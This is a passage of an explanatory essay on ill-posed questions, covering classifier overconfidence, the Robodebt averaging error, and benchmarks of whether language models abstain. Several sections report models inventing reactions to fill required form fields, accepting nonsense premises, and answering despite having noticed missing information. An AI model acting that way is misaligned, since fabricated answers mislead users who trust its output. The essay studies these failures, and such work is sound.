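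Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images. Their program repeatedly altered pictures at random and kept any alteration that raised a classifier's top probability for some class. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced pictures that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool with random pixels. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59 per cent, although the program found pictures for 45 classes that scored at least 99 per cent. Regular patterns worked better, reaching a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds. Some of them had a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. A classifier only has to learn what separates baseballs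 from the other 999 classes, and red stitching may be enough.

Nguyen and his colleagues tried to fix this by retraining the digit network with an extra class for nonsense pictures, or "fooling images", but they could still produce new pictures that fooled it, even after many rounds.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this kind of failure. A ReLU network, a very common type, is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to the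 distance, and the top probability approaches 1. For example, if the linear functions have no constant term, invented scores of 2, 1 and 0 for an input far out become 20, 10 and 0 for an input ten times as far out in the same direction.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. It does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Softmax alone doesn't cause the high confidence, since Hein and his colleagues also proved that a different type of network, whose scores depend on closeness to stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. For ordinary networks, they proposed extra training that rewards equal probabilities on noise images, and this reduced confidence on noise and also on unrelated photographs.

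### Pictures that fit no class

Researchers have since developed many methods for recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes, a task they call out-of-distribution detection. The simplest rejects a picture if its top softmax probability is below a threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that this probability is also still the standard warning sign for ordinary misclassifications. They point out that working systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. One network they examined describes each picture by 768 features, and small changes to these features in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the top probability practically unchanged. Their detector also compares a picture's features with those of correctly classified training pictures. It matched or improved on the top probability in 382 of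 385 tests, but these tests concerned familiar objects given the wrong label, which is an easier problem than recognising that a teapot is neither a cat nor a dog.

People testing out-of-distribution detection methods usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar pictures, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models this way in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors using softmax probability and related scores accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

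Li and colleagues explain that a low top probability shows indecision between the classes, not that the input belongs to none of them. A photograph of several familiar objects can split the probabilities although nothing in it is new. Conversely, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues also tried adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. An extra class helps if its training examples resemble the inputs that turn up later, but often nobody knows what those will be.

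In September 2026 detection was still poor on hard cases. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from errors in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The test contains 655 pictures that carry one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels but show something outside all of them, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every usable combination of model and detector accepted at least 51 per cent of these pictures. One strong classifier, paired with the best detector for each collection, accepted 65 per cent of them, compared with between 1.2 and 48.2 per cent on eleven older collections. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar picture is therefore weak evidence about another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports the same difficulty across seventeen image domains, where the method with the lowest average error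 failed badly on ImageNet. It warns that extra reference data can shift the failure elsewhere without removing it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures to written names. With a generated list of plausible alternative names, the best model still accepted about 51 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures. When the researchers gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the figure fell to 6 per cent. The drop shows that the model had extracted enough information from most of the pictures, but its list of options lacked the correct names. Supplying those names isn't a practical way to detect unfamiliar objects, because it requires knowing the answers in advance.

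A user can check a confident label with a simple version of these experiments, by giving the classifier pictures that certainly fit none of its classes. A plain grey card is worth trying, but pictures of things that closely resemble a class without belonging to it are more revealing. If these pictures get probabilities similar to the original label's, that label's high probability is no reason to believe that any class fits. A classifier that gives them low probabilities may still fail on the next unfamiliar object, as the uneven results above suggest.

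### Forms that language models fill in

A language model that writes prose can always reply that there isn't enough information. But companies often ask for the reply as a form that another program can read, usually in JSON, a text format with named fields. The form's designer can make some fields compulsory or restrict them to a few permitted values, which can leave no way to reply that information is missing. Most tests of whether models decline unanswerable questions let them reply in prose, so they don't cover this problem.

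Usman (2026), an independent researcher, varied only the format in the preprint *PhantomFill*. He generated forty social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. He then asked models how people were reacting. Any specific claim about what the replies said had to be invented.

Each model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. The third was a form without these options, so the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction. A program scored the forms, counting any concrete value as an invention, and another language model judged the prose. Each model did 40 trials in each format, except that Claude Opus did 53 with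 each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with an escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

*Share of replies with invented reactions. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run.*

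The effect of the form was clearest in GPT-5.5, which produced an invented reaction in one of 40 prose answers, none of the forms with an escape option, and all 40 forms with required fields. The required-field answers included, for example, a report that opinion was "mixed" and a list of three themes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0 to 13 per cent for prose and 91 to 100 per cent for required fields, too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation.

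The other results give less support to Usman's claim that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. The nine open-weight models invented reactions in 91 per cent of their prose answers on average, so the required fields could add at most 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often in the forms than in prose. Of the 13 models, only GPT-5.5 went from almost never inventing reactions in prose to always inventing them in the forms.

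An escape option helped GPT-5.5, which always used it, and Claude Opus, which usually did. The paper's abstract says that all nine open-weight models ignored it, but the larger Gemma model took it in 40 per cent of trials. For the other eight, the option made little or no difference. Usman also tried software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form but permits "insufficient evidence" and empty values. Five open-weight models, with 40 trials each, never used an escape in the three fields that he counted as inventions, but they used one 12 times in a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. He concludes that the models avoid the option wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. The counts establish this pattern but not its cause.

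Some models refused to fill in the required form and wrote an explanation in prose instead. Claude Haiku did so in all 40 trials, and Opus in 39 of 53. Such a reply is honest, but a program that expects the form cannot read it and treats it as a crash. Haiku invented reactions in 55 per cent of its prose answers, so its refusals do not reflect general caution.

Instructing models not to guess did not reliably stop them from inventing answers. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction had cut inventions in prose from 39 to 4 per cent. With required fields, it changed nothing for four of the six models Usman tried, in ten trials each, although it stopped one, Phi-4, from inventing anything. A company that relied on such an instruction could lose its protection when it switched from prose to forms.

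A second experiment used 20 customer-support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment every time, for example writing "frustrated" on a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints on 3 tickets but never invented a quotation, because it used that field to write that no quote was available. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the model "quotes customers it never heard". Fields with a fixed list of options, such as sentiment, are more worrying than text fields because the model can't indicate that information is missing unless the designer adds an option for it.

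The three Claude models did not invent anything about the customers in any format. Opus reported insufficient data in a small form of its own design, which a program can at least read. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were due to the missing evidence.

The inputs were artificial and in English, and they covered only two situations. Usman also reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through command-line tools that may add hidden instructions. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as general rates. Anyone can repeat the test on their own form with two runs, one with the evidence removed from the input and one with it restored. If both runs return equally definite values, the values in the first came from the form and the model's tendencies. Adding "insufficient evidence" to every required list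 is sensible, as is checking whether the model ever returns it.

### Values for undefined cases

Some procedures can signal that there is no answer, but lose the signal in a later step. Computers usually handle decimals with floating-point arithmetic, whose rules give a result for every operation. Dividing 0 by 0 or taking the square root of −1 returns a value called "not a number", or NaN. Further arithmetic normally passes it on, so NaN + 1 is also NaN. Someone who sees NaN at the end of a long calculation knows that some step had no numerical answer.

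The warning disappears when the program has to choose between yes and no. By the rules, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number. Suppose an alarm sounds if the average temperature in a boiler is above 100 degrees. If the sensors fail and record nothing, the program divides a total of 0 by a count of 0, gets NaN and checks whether NaN is greater than 100. It isn't, so the alarm stays silent, just as it does when the boiler is safe. The alarm would have sounded if the programmer had written the rule to keep it silent only when the average is at most 100.

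Other systems return an ordinary value from the start, as the proof-checking language Lean does when it defines division by zero as zero. Similarly, a database search that finds nothing returns an empty list, and the count of an empty list is 0. Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* shows how this misleads people. In its imagined example, someone asks a typical database which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns "Nil", meaning the empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and gets "No", which sounds like good news, then asks how many passed and gets "Zero". Only then does the user ask whether the university gave the course that term and learn that it didn't.

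All four replies are correct. Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling, and he explained the failure with a notion slightly broader than presupposition. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" does not strictly presuppose that Sandy took them, because "no" is true if she stayed at home. But "no" is the only direct answer that leaves open whether she took them. Someone who knew she had stayed at home would have no reason to ask, so people who ask reveal that they believe she took the exam. If she didn't, a bare "no" reinforces their mistake. Kaplan called such a belief a presumption of the question, which may follow from all but one of the direct answers, whereas a presupposition follows from every one.

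Kaplan built a query system, CO-OP, that corrects such presumptions. It represents "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the full query finds nothing, CO-OP separately checks the nine smaller connected parts of the chain, including "students that got Fs" and "Linguistics courses". If it finds no Linguistics courses, it replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This tells the user both that nobody got an F in one and why. The wording is suitably cautious, since a course may exist without being in the database.

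CO-OP needs only the structure of the question and the database for this, not any knowledge of universities. But the number of parts can grow quickly. *A Brief Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Corella and Lewison, 2009) notes that a query with *N* independent terms has 2^*N* − 2 shorter versions, or 1,022 for ten terms. A program can look for a few useful ones instead of all of them. However, the medical database ClinicalTrials.gov, which the paper also describes, responded to a failed search by suggesting every shorter search that would succeed.

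CO-OP makes these checks only when the result is empty. If a system makes no such checks, its user can also ask the opposite question. If nobody failed and nobody passed, then nobody took the course. Asking both questions also reveals NaN, which is neither above 100 nor at most 100. For questions about "everyone", the sign of an empty class is that both answers are yes, because by the usual rules of logic "everyone passed" and "everyone failed" are both true of a class with no students.

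### Twenty-six numbers from one total

When many answers fit the data, a procedure can pick one by regularisation, which means adding an assumption. A common assumption is that the unknown numbers have the smallest sum of squares consistent with the data.

Suppose that 26 unknown numbers add up to *S*. Infinitely many lists fit. To find the one with the smallest sum of squares, write each number as *S*/26 plus a deviation *d*. The deviations must add up to 0, because the 26 equal shares already make *S*. When we square the numbers and add them up, the terms that contain a single *d* therefore cancel, and the total is

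*S*²/26 + (the sum of the squared deviations).

The first part is fixed and the second cannot be negative, so the total is smallest when every deviation is 0. Each of the 26 numbers is then *S*/26.

The result is exact and unique, but only *S* comes from the data, and the equal shares come from the preference for small squares. Someone who preferred the list with the fewest non-zero entries would put all of *S* in one place and 0 in the other 25, and would then have to choose among 26 such lists.

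Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically gave a total for the year. The government divided that total equally among the year's roughly 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate what people should have received. Dividing the total equally gives the same answer as the smallest-squares rule, although people who do it probably don't have that rule in mind.

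An invented example shows what can go wrong. A claimant earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, so her annual income is 26,000 dollars. The benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 150 dollars until nothing is left. In a fortnight with no income, she is entitled to the full 600 dollars. In a fortnight with 2,000 dollars of income, the reduction would be 925 dollars, more than the whole benefit, so she gets nothing. She reports her income correctly and receives 13 × 600 = 7,800 dollars over the year, exactly what the rules allow.

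Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The reduction is then half of 850 dollars, or 425 dollars, which leaves an entitlement of 175 dollars. For each of the 13 fortnights in which she received 600 dollars, the calculation gives an overpayment of 425 dollars, so the total debt comes to 13 × 425 = 5,525 dollars, when she actually owes nothing. If the agency also credited her with 175 dollars for each fortnight in which she worked, the false debt would fall to 3,250 dollars.

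The annual total alone could not determine what she should have received. If she had earned all 26,000 dollars in a single fortnight, she would have been entitled to the full benefit of 600 dollars in each of the other 25, for a total of 15,000 dollars. If she had earned 1,300 dollars in each of 20 fortnights, she would have been entitled to 25 dollars in each of those and 600 in each of the other six, for a total of 4,100 dollars. These are the two extremes under the invented rules. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives a benefit of 175 dollars in each, or 4,550 dollars in total, which is close to the lower extreme.

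Averaging causes an error here because the benefit ignores the first 150 dollars of income and stops falling at zero. Suppose the benefit were 600 dollars minus a quarter of all income. She would receive 100 dollars in each working fortnight and 600 in each of the others, which makes 9,100 dollars over the year. With the averaged income she would receive 350 dollars in all 26 fortnights, which is also 9,100. Under that rule, the annual total would be enough to calculate her entitlement for the year, and the guess about individual fortnights would do no harm. Whether filled-in numbers cause an error therefore depends on what people calculate from them as well as on how accurate they are.

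### What Robodebt cost

The scheme ran from 2016 to 2019, when a court ruled it illegal. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The commission found that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals, pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused at least three known suicides.

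Victims brought a class action in 2019, and in 2020 the government reached a settlement that covered 400,000 people. It dealt with more than A$720 million that the government had claimed unlawfully and a further A$400 million in demands without a legal basis, and added A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence and the victims appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which would be the largest class-action payout in the country's history. The deal still needed a court's approval when the government announced it. With legal and administrative costs, the sum could rise to A$548 million. The new settlement brings the government's total repayment and compensation costs to A$2.4 billion.

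TRT World also reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion. The 2020 settlement returned much less than that, so the figure is more likely to be what the government claimed than what people paid.

The arithmetic in such a case can be correct. An official who rechecked the division would confirm that 26,000 ÷ 26 is 1,000, just as the courier's clerk could confirm the average of the postcodes. The mistake shows up when someone compares the filled-in numbers with the real ones, which for earnings are on record. A payslip from any fortnight the invented claimant worked would have shown that they did not earn 1,000 dollars in it. The scheme had little or no human oversight, so nobody was in a position to make that comparison before a demand went out.

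A yearly total can still help find false reports. If a person reported income for all 26 fortnights and the reports add up to 15,000 dollars, but the employer paid 26,000, something is wrong and an official has good reason to ask about it. But if the person reported only the 13 fortnights they were on benefit, the two figures cover different periods and needn't match.

### When the added assumption is sound

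Regularisation gives a sound answer when the assumption it adds is true. For someone on a steady salary, *S*/26 is the right fortnightly income, and asking for 26 payslips would waste time. Stating the assumption along with the answer lets other people check whether the answer is sound.

Regularisation can also stabilise a calculation. The nearly parallel equations discussed earlier, x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, had a solution that jumped when the last figure became 2.0002. Suppose we instead look for the x and y that minimise the squared errors in the two equations plus a penalty of one-thousandth of x² + y². Both unknowns then come out within a thousandth of 1, whether the last figure is 2.0001 or 2.0002. If x and y are the weights of two halves of a carefully divided loaf, this answer is much better, because we already had good reason to think the weights were about equal and a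 rounding error no longer makes them come out very different.

If the true values are x = 0 and y = 2, the method still gives the same stable answer, which is badly wrong. The penalty restores uniqueness and stability in Hadamard's sense, but it cannot make the assumption true. Trying a different reasonable assumption is therefore a good test. If we assumed instead that x is close to 0, we would get a y close to 2, and the equations would fit almost perfectly under either assumption. Only the sum x + y would stay nearly the same, because the separate values depend on what we assumed about the loaf.

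The test entitles the invented claimant to 4,550 dollars if her income was even and 7,800 dollars if she earned it in 13 equal payments. The annual total gives no reason to prefer the first figure. A letter could have told her that she owed 5,525 dollars if she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and asked whether she had.

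## Testing whether people and language models reject a bad question

Schoolchildren and language models can reject a question in words, which a program that can only return numbers cannot do. Researchers can therefore give them ill-posed questions and count the objections. The best-known question of this kind is about the age of a ship's captain.

### The captain's age

In the 1840s, the novelist Gustave Flaubert made up a problem in a letter to his sister, who was learning geometry. He described a ship's cargo, its passengers and the wind, then asked how old the captain was. Around 1979, researchers at a mathematics-teaching institute in Grenoble gave primary-school pupils a shorter version: if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, how old is the captain? Most pupils worked out an age from the two numbers, for example by adding them to get 36.

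The pupils needed no further mathematics to see that the animals have nothing to do with the captain's age. The usual explanation is that school had taught them not to check whether a problem makes sense. Guy Brousseau, a French researcher on mathematics teaching, used the term *didactic contract* for the unspoken expectations that teachers and pupils have of each other. Pupils learn that every problem has a numerical answer and that they should use the figures in the text to get it. These expectations usually serve them well, because a child can often get the mark by picking a likely operation without understanding the story, and gains nothing by questioning it.

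Later research mostly supports this explanation. In 1983 the German researcher Hendrik Radatz reported that children in their third and fourth years of school were more likely than beginners to calculate something from a text that contained no question. If immaturity were the cause, the older children should have done better.

Some children do think about the story, but only to choose a calculation. Katherine Merseth's 1993 essay *How Old Is the Shepherd?* describes a pupil who was asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil tried adding and subtracting, rejected 130 and 120 as too old, then divided 125 by 5 and settled on 25. Knowing roughly how old shepherds are, the pupil could pick one answer from several, much as a regularised procedure does.

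The habit also leads to wrong answers to good questions. In the 1990s Lieven Verschaffel and his colleagues in Belgium asked ten- and eleven-year-olds how many 1-metre planks a man can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. Most answered 10, but the correct answer is 8, because each plank yields only two whole pieces. Warning pupils that some problems might be odd improved the results only a little.

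People can also reply with a range instead of an exact number or a refusal. In 2018 a district of the Chinese city of Nanchong set the ship problem in a primary-school exam. One pupil gave about as full an answer as anyone could, saying that the captain must be at least 18 because only an adult may command a ship.

A child may see that a worksheet question is silly and answer it anyway to please the teacher, so the number written down doesn't show what the child believed. Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty.

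### Nonsense questions and invented sayings

In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker tried some nonsense questions on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had recently opened to selected users. He asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 answered that it takes two. It also answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

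GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. Lacker's prompt began with several ordinary questions, each followed by a direct answer, so the most likely continuation was another direct answer. Nick Cammarata soon tried a prompt describing an AI that answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 flagged nonsense questions and still answered ordinary ones, so Lacker's result didn't show that it was unable to tell them apart. It remained unclear whether GPT-3 would object without such a prompt, which people who ask an ill-posed question by mistake have no reason to include.

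In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, would explain sayings they had just made up if they typed the phrase followed by "meaning". For "you can't lick a badger twice", the summary gave the meaning as being unable to deceive someone a second time. That is a fairly good guess at what a person might mean by the phrase, but the summary mistakenly accepted the search's premise that it was an established saying.

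In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how much such a presupposition matters. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference, and kept only those that never occurred in a huge collection of web pages, books and articles. When they asked six small open-weight models whether these things exist, the models failed to deny it or express doubt in 16.2 per cent of cases. When they asked what the names mean, which takes their existence for granted, the models failed in 33.4 per cent.

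Some of these failures are debatable. The list includes "levamisole dermatitis", and a reader can work out what that would mean, since levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Jung and Gonen count any information about it as an invention. Their comparison is still a useful reminder to check whether the thing an unfamiliar term names exists before asking what it is.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

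Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. They assembled 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they grouped into six kinds, and included answerable ones for comparison. In the table, the dog example is theirs, and the others are for illustration.

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people were in London at noon on 1 June 1750? | No record survives |
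| False premise | How old is the present king of France? | France has no king |
| Stale | Who won last night's match? | The model's training data are older than the match |
| Subjective | What is the best colour for a kitchen? | People differ |
| Underspecified context | The vet prescribed 5 mg per kg. How much should I give my dog? | The dog's weight is missing |
| Underspecified intent | How can I get to the bank? | "Bank" has two meanings |

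The questions about London and the match are well-posed, since each has one right answer, even though the model doesn't have it. A total score for all six kinds of question therefore combines cases where the model lacks the answer with cases where the question is defective.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should have. This rate ranged from nearly perfect on one collection of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical collection. On average, it hardly differed between versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

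Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers usually train them on problems whose answers a program can check. Kirichenko and her colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions were worse even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved their answers to good questions.

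Two models are limited evidence for a general claim, but there is some further evidence. With a longer chain of working, one of the two answered answerable questions more accurately but abstained either as often as before or less often, depending on the collection. Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

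The marking adds some uncertainty. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human markers 88 per cent of the time. The researchers checked it on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. If it misclassified reasoning models' replies more often, that could account for part of the 24 per cent.

All these models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how often current models abstain. One of its findings agrees with Cammarata's. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when an instruction described the situations in which they shouldn't answer, and needless abstentions didn't increase much.

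### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench covers more recent models. Its second version, from 2026, consists of 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms. *Benchmarking “Bullshit Detection”*, an independent analysis by the blogger Ashita Orbis, quotes one about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in overloaded databases, which makes no sense because the pylorus is the outlet of the stomach.

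Three language models classify each reply as a clear rejection, a partial challenge or an acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Clear rejection rates ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
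| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models don't always do better, as the two Gemini scores show. Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to *BullshitBench v2* on 7 May 2026. It clearly rejected 34 questions and partly challenged 39, so it did worse than GPT-5.4's best configuration. Arena found that larger models tended to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did far worse than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion.

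Arena reports that the judges agree roughly 80 per cent of the time, while Ashita Orbis found that they were not unanimous on 30 per cent of replies. These figures are compatible, because if every split was two to one, a randomly chosen pair of judges would agree on the unanimous 70 per cent and a third of the rest, which makes 80 per cent. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because there are only three verdicts. A standard measure that allows for chance came to 0.664, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but this much disagreement between judges could not produce the gap between 2 and 91 per cent by chance.

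One of the three judges is a Claude model, and the blogger Ashita Orbis suspected that it favoured other Claude models. Orbis's analysis of 8,000 replies did not support this. Only GPT-5.2 showed a visible preference, giving OpenAI's models 0.261 points more than the other two judges did, on a scale from 0 to 2. The final score is the mean of the three judges' scores, so this raises OpenAI's models by only about 0.09 points. Orbis disclosed using Claude Code, a tool built on the leading models, for the analysis. Gostev's data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

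A more serious objection is that the judges mark how a model replies, which is not quite the same as recognising nonsense. One question was about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, but then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges marked the reply as accepting the nonsense. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a longer critique, says the benchmark "conflates detection capability with response style".

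The judges' marking is defensible, because a user could easily use the scoring system and forget the caveat. The problem also affects few replies. A search for telltale phrases found explicit objections in about 6 per cent of the replies marked as accepting nonsense. Giving each of these replies 1 point instead of 0 would raise the scores of Google's models by an average of 0.050 points and those of Anthropic's by 0.012, far too little to close the gap between them.

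Arena also concludes that extra reasoning made most models outside the Claude family worse at spotting nonsense, and suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, which would make them resemble the pupils in Grenoble. However, the average loss that Ashita Orbis calculated for these models was only 0.037 points out of 2. Reasoning also made their replies longer, and the judges mark a reply down if the answer outweighs the objection. The Arena result therefore only weakly supports the larger drop in AbstentionBench.

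All 100 questions are nonsense, and Arena's account of the method mentions no sensible ones for comparison. A program that replied "this question makes no sense" to everything would therefore score 100 per cent. Nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves like this, but its 91 per cent score doesn't show whether it also rejects good questions that merely sound odd. Jung and Gonen did check for this, and found that the models that abstained most often on invented names also tended to abstain more often on real ones.

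### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above 0. Developers who train and select models by such scores will tend to produce models that guess.

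Kalai and his colleagues propose a penalty for mistakes. The testers choose a confidence level *t* and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average result of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore pays only when *p* is greater than *t*.

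If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and a model that answers with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average. That is a gain of 0.6 points if the model is 90 per cent likely to be right, zero at 75 per cent, and a loss of 1 point at 50 per cent.

The argument covers any uncertain answer, but it extends easily to ill-posed questions. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a question is ill-posed, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly if it isn't. No definite answer to an ill-posed question is right, so the chance of a right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Under ordinary marking, the model should answer. With the penalty of 3 points, it should abstain, because answering would score an average of 4 × 0.63 − 3 = −0.48.

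Adding some ill-posed questions to an ordinary test might not be enough. If the testers gave 1 point for abstaining on an ill-posed question but deducted nothing for mistakes, abstaining in this example would earn 0.3 points on average and answering would earn 0.63. If a test, like most school exams, contains no ill-posed questions, a model or a pupil can only lose by raising objections.

The penalty works only if the model's estimate of its chance of being correct is roughly accurate. A model that is 95 per cent sure of a meaningless answer will still give it when *t* is 0.75. The argument also depends on the model being able to tell when a question may be bad, which researchers have tested separately.

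### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information. Another language model read their working and recorded whether they had recognised that something was missing. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 recognised this in 45.3 per cent of cases but abstained in only 18.6 per cent. A model from the Qwen3 family recognised it in 52.9 per cent and abstained in 21.1 per cent. Both models still answered about three in five of the questions they had recognised as incomplete.

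Out of every 100 questions, the DeepSeek model answered about 81 when it should have abstained. In most of these cases, about 55, it showed no sign of having recognised the gap, and in the other 27 or so it had recognised the gap but answered anyway.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They tested five reasoning models on deliberately flawed mathematics problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. In some failures, the model invented information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it repeated itself until it reached its length limit. For example, when one problem used an undefined operation, the model repeatedly identified the omission and started again.

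The researchers interrupted the models' working at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often did so correctly. But that request is a loaded question that reveals the problem has no answer, so a good explanation doesn't show that the model already knew.

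Their next experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained simple classifiers to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones using only the numbers inside a model as it worked. By the time the model finished, most of these classifiers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Those numbers therefore contained information, in some form, about whether a problem was answerable, though this alone doesn't show that the model could use it.

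Liu and colleagues used such signals to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. One small model's rate of correct abstention rose from 16.9 to 60.9 per cent, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0 to 60.9 per cent. Encouraging the model to say "I don't know" to every problem would have reduced accuracy much more, so the signals identify the bad problems fairly well. "Knowingly" is still a strong word, because the signals are only a pattern of numbers that a classifier can read.

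### Rewarding a better reply

Because some models recognise that a question lacks information but answer anyway, several groups have tried changing the rewards in training. Gu and colleagues trained their two models to decide first whether a question is answerable, and to stop at once if it isn't. On a question with missing information, abstaining earned 1 point for the outcome and answering earned 0. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. The model earned another point whenever its reply matched its own judgement of whether the question was answerable.

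After training, the DeepSeek model's abstention rate on bad questions rose from 18.6 to 88.5 per cent. The share of good questions it answered fell from 100 to 92.4 per cent, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8 to 86.8 per cent. The Qwen3 model abstained on only 72.4 per cent of bad questions. It now abstained almost every time it recognised that information was missing, but it still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. A written instruction to check for missing information, without any training, raised the DeepSeek model's abstention rate to 52.7 per cent and lowered its share of correct answers only to 89.1 per cent.

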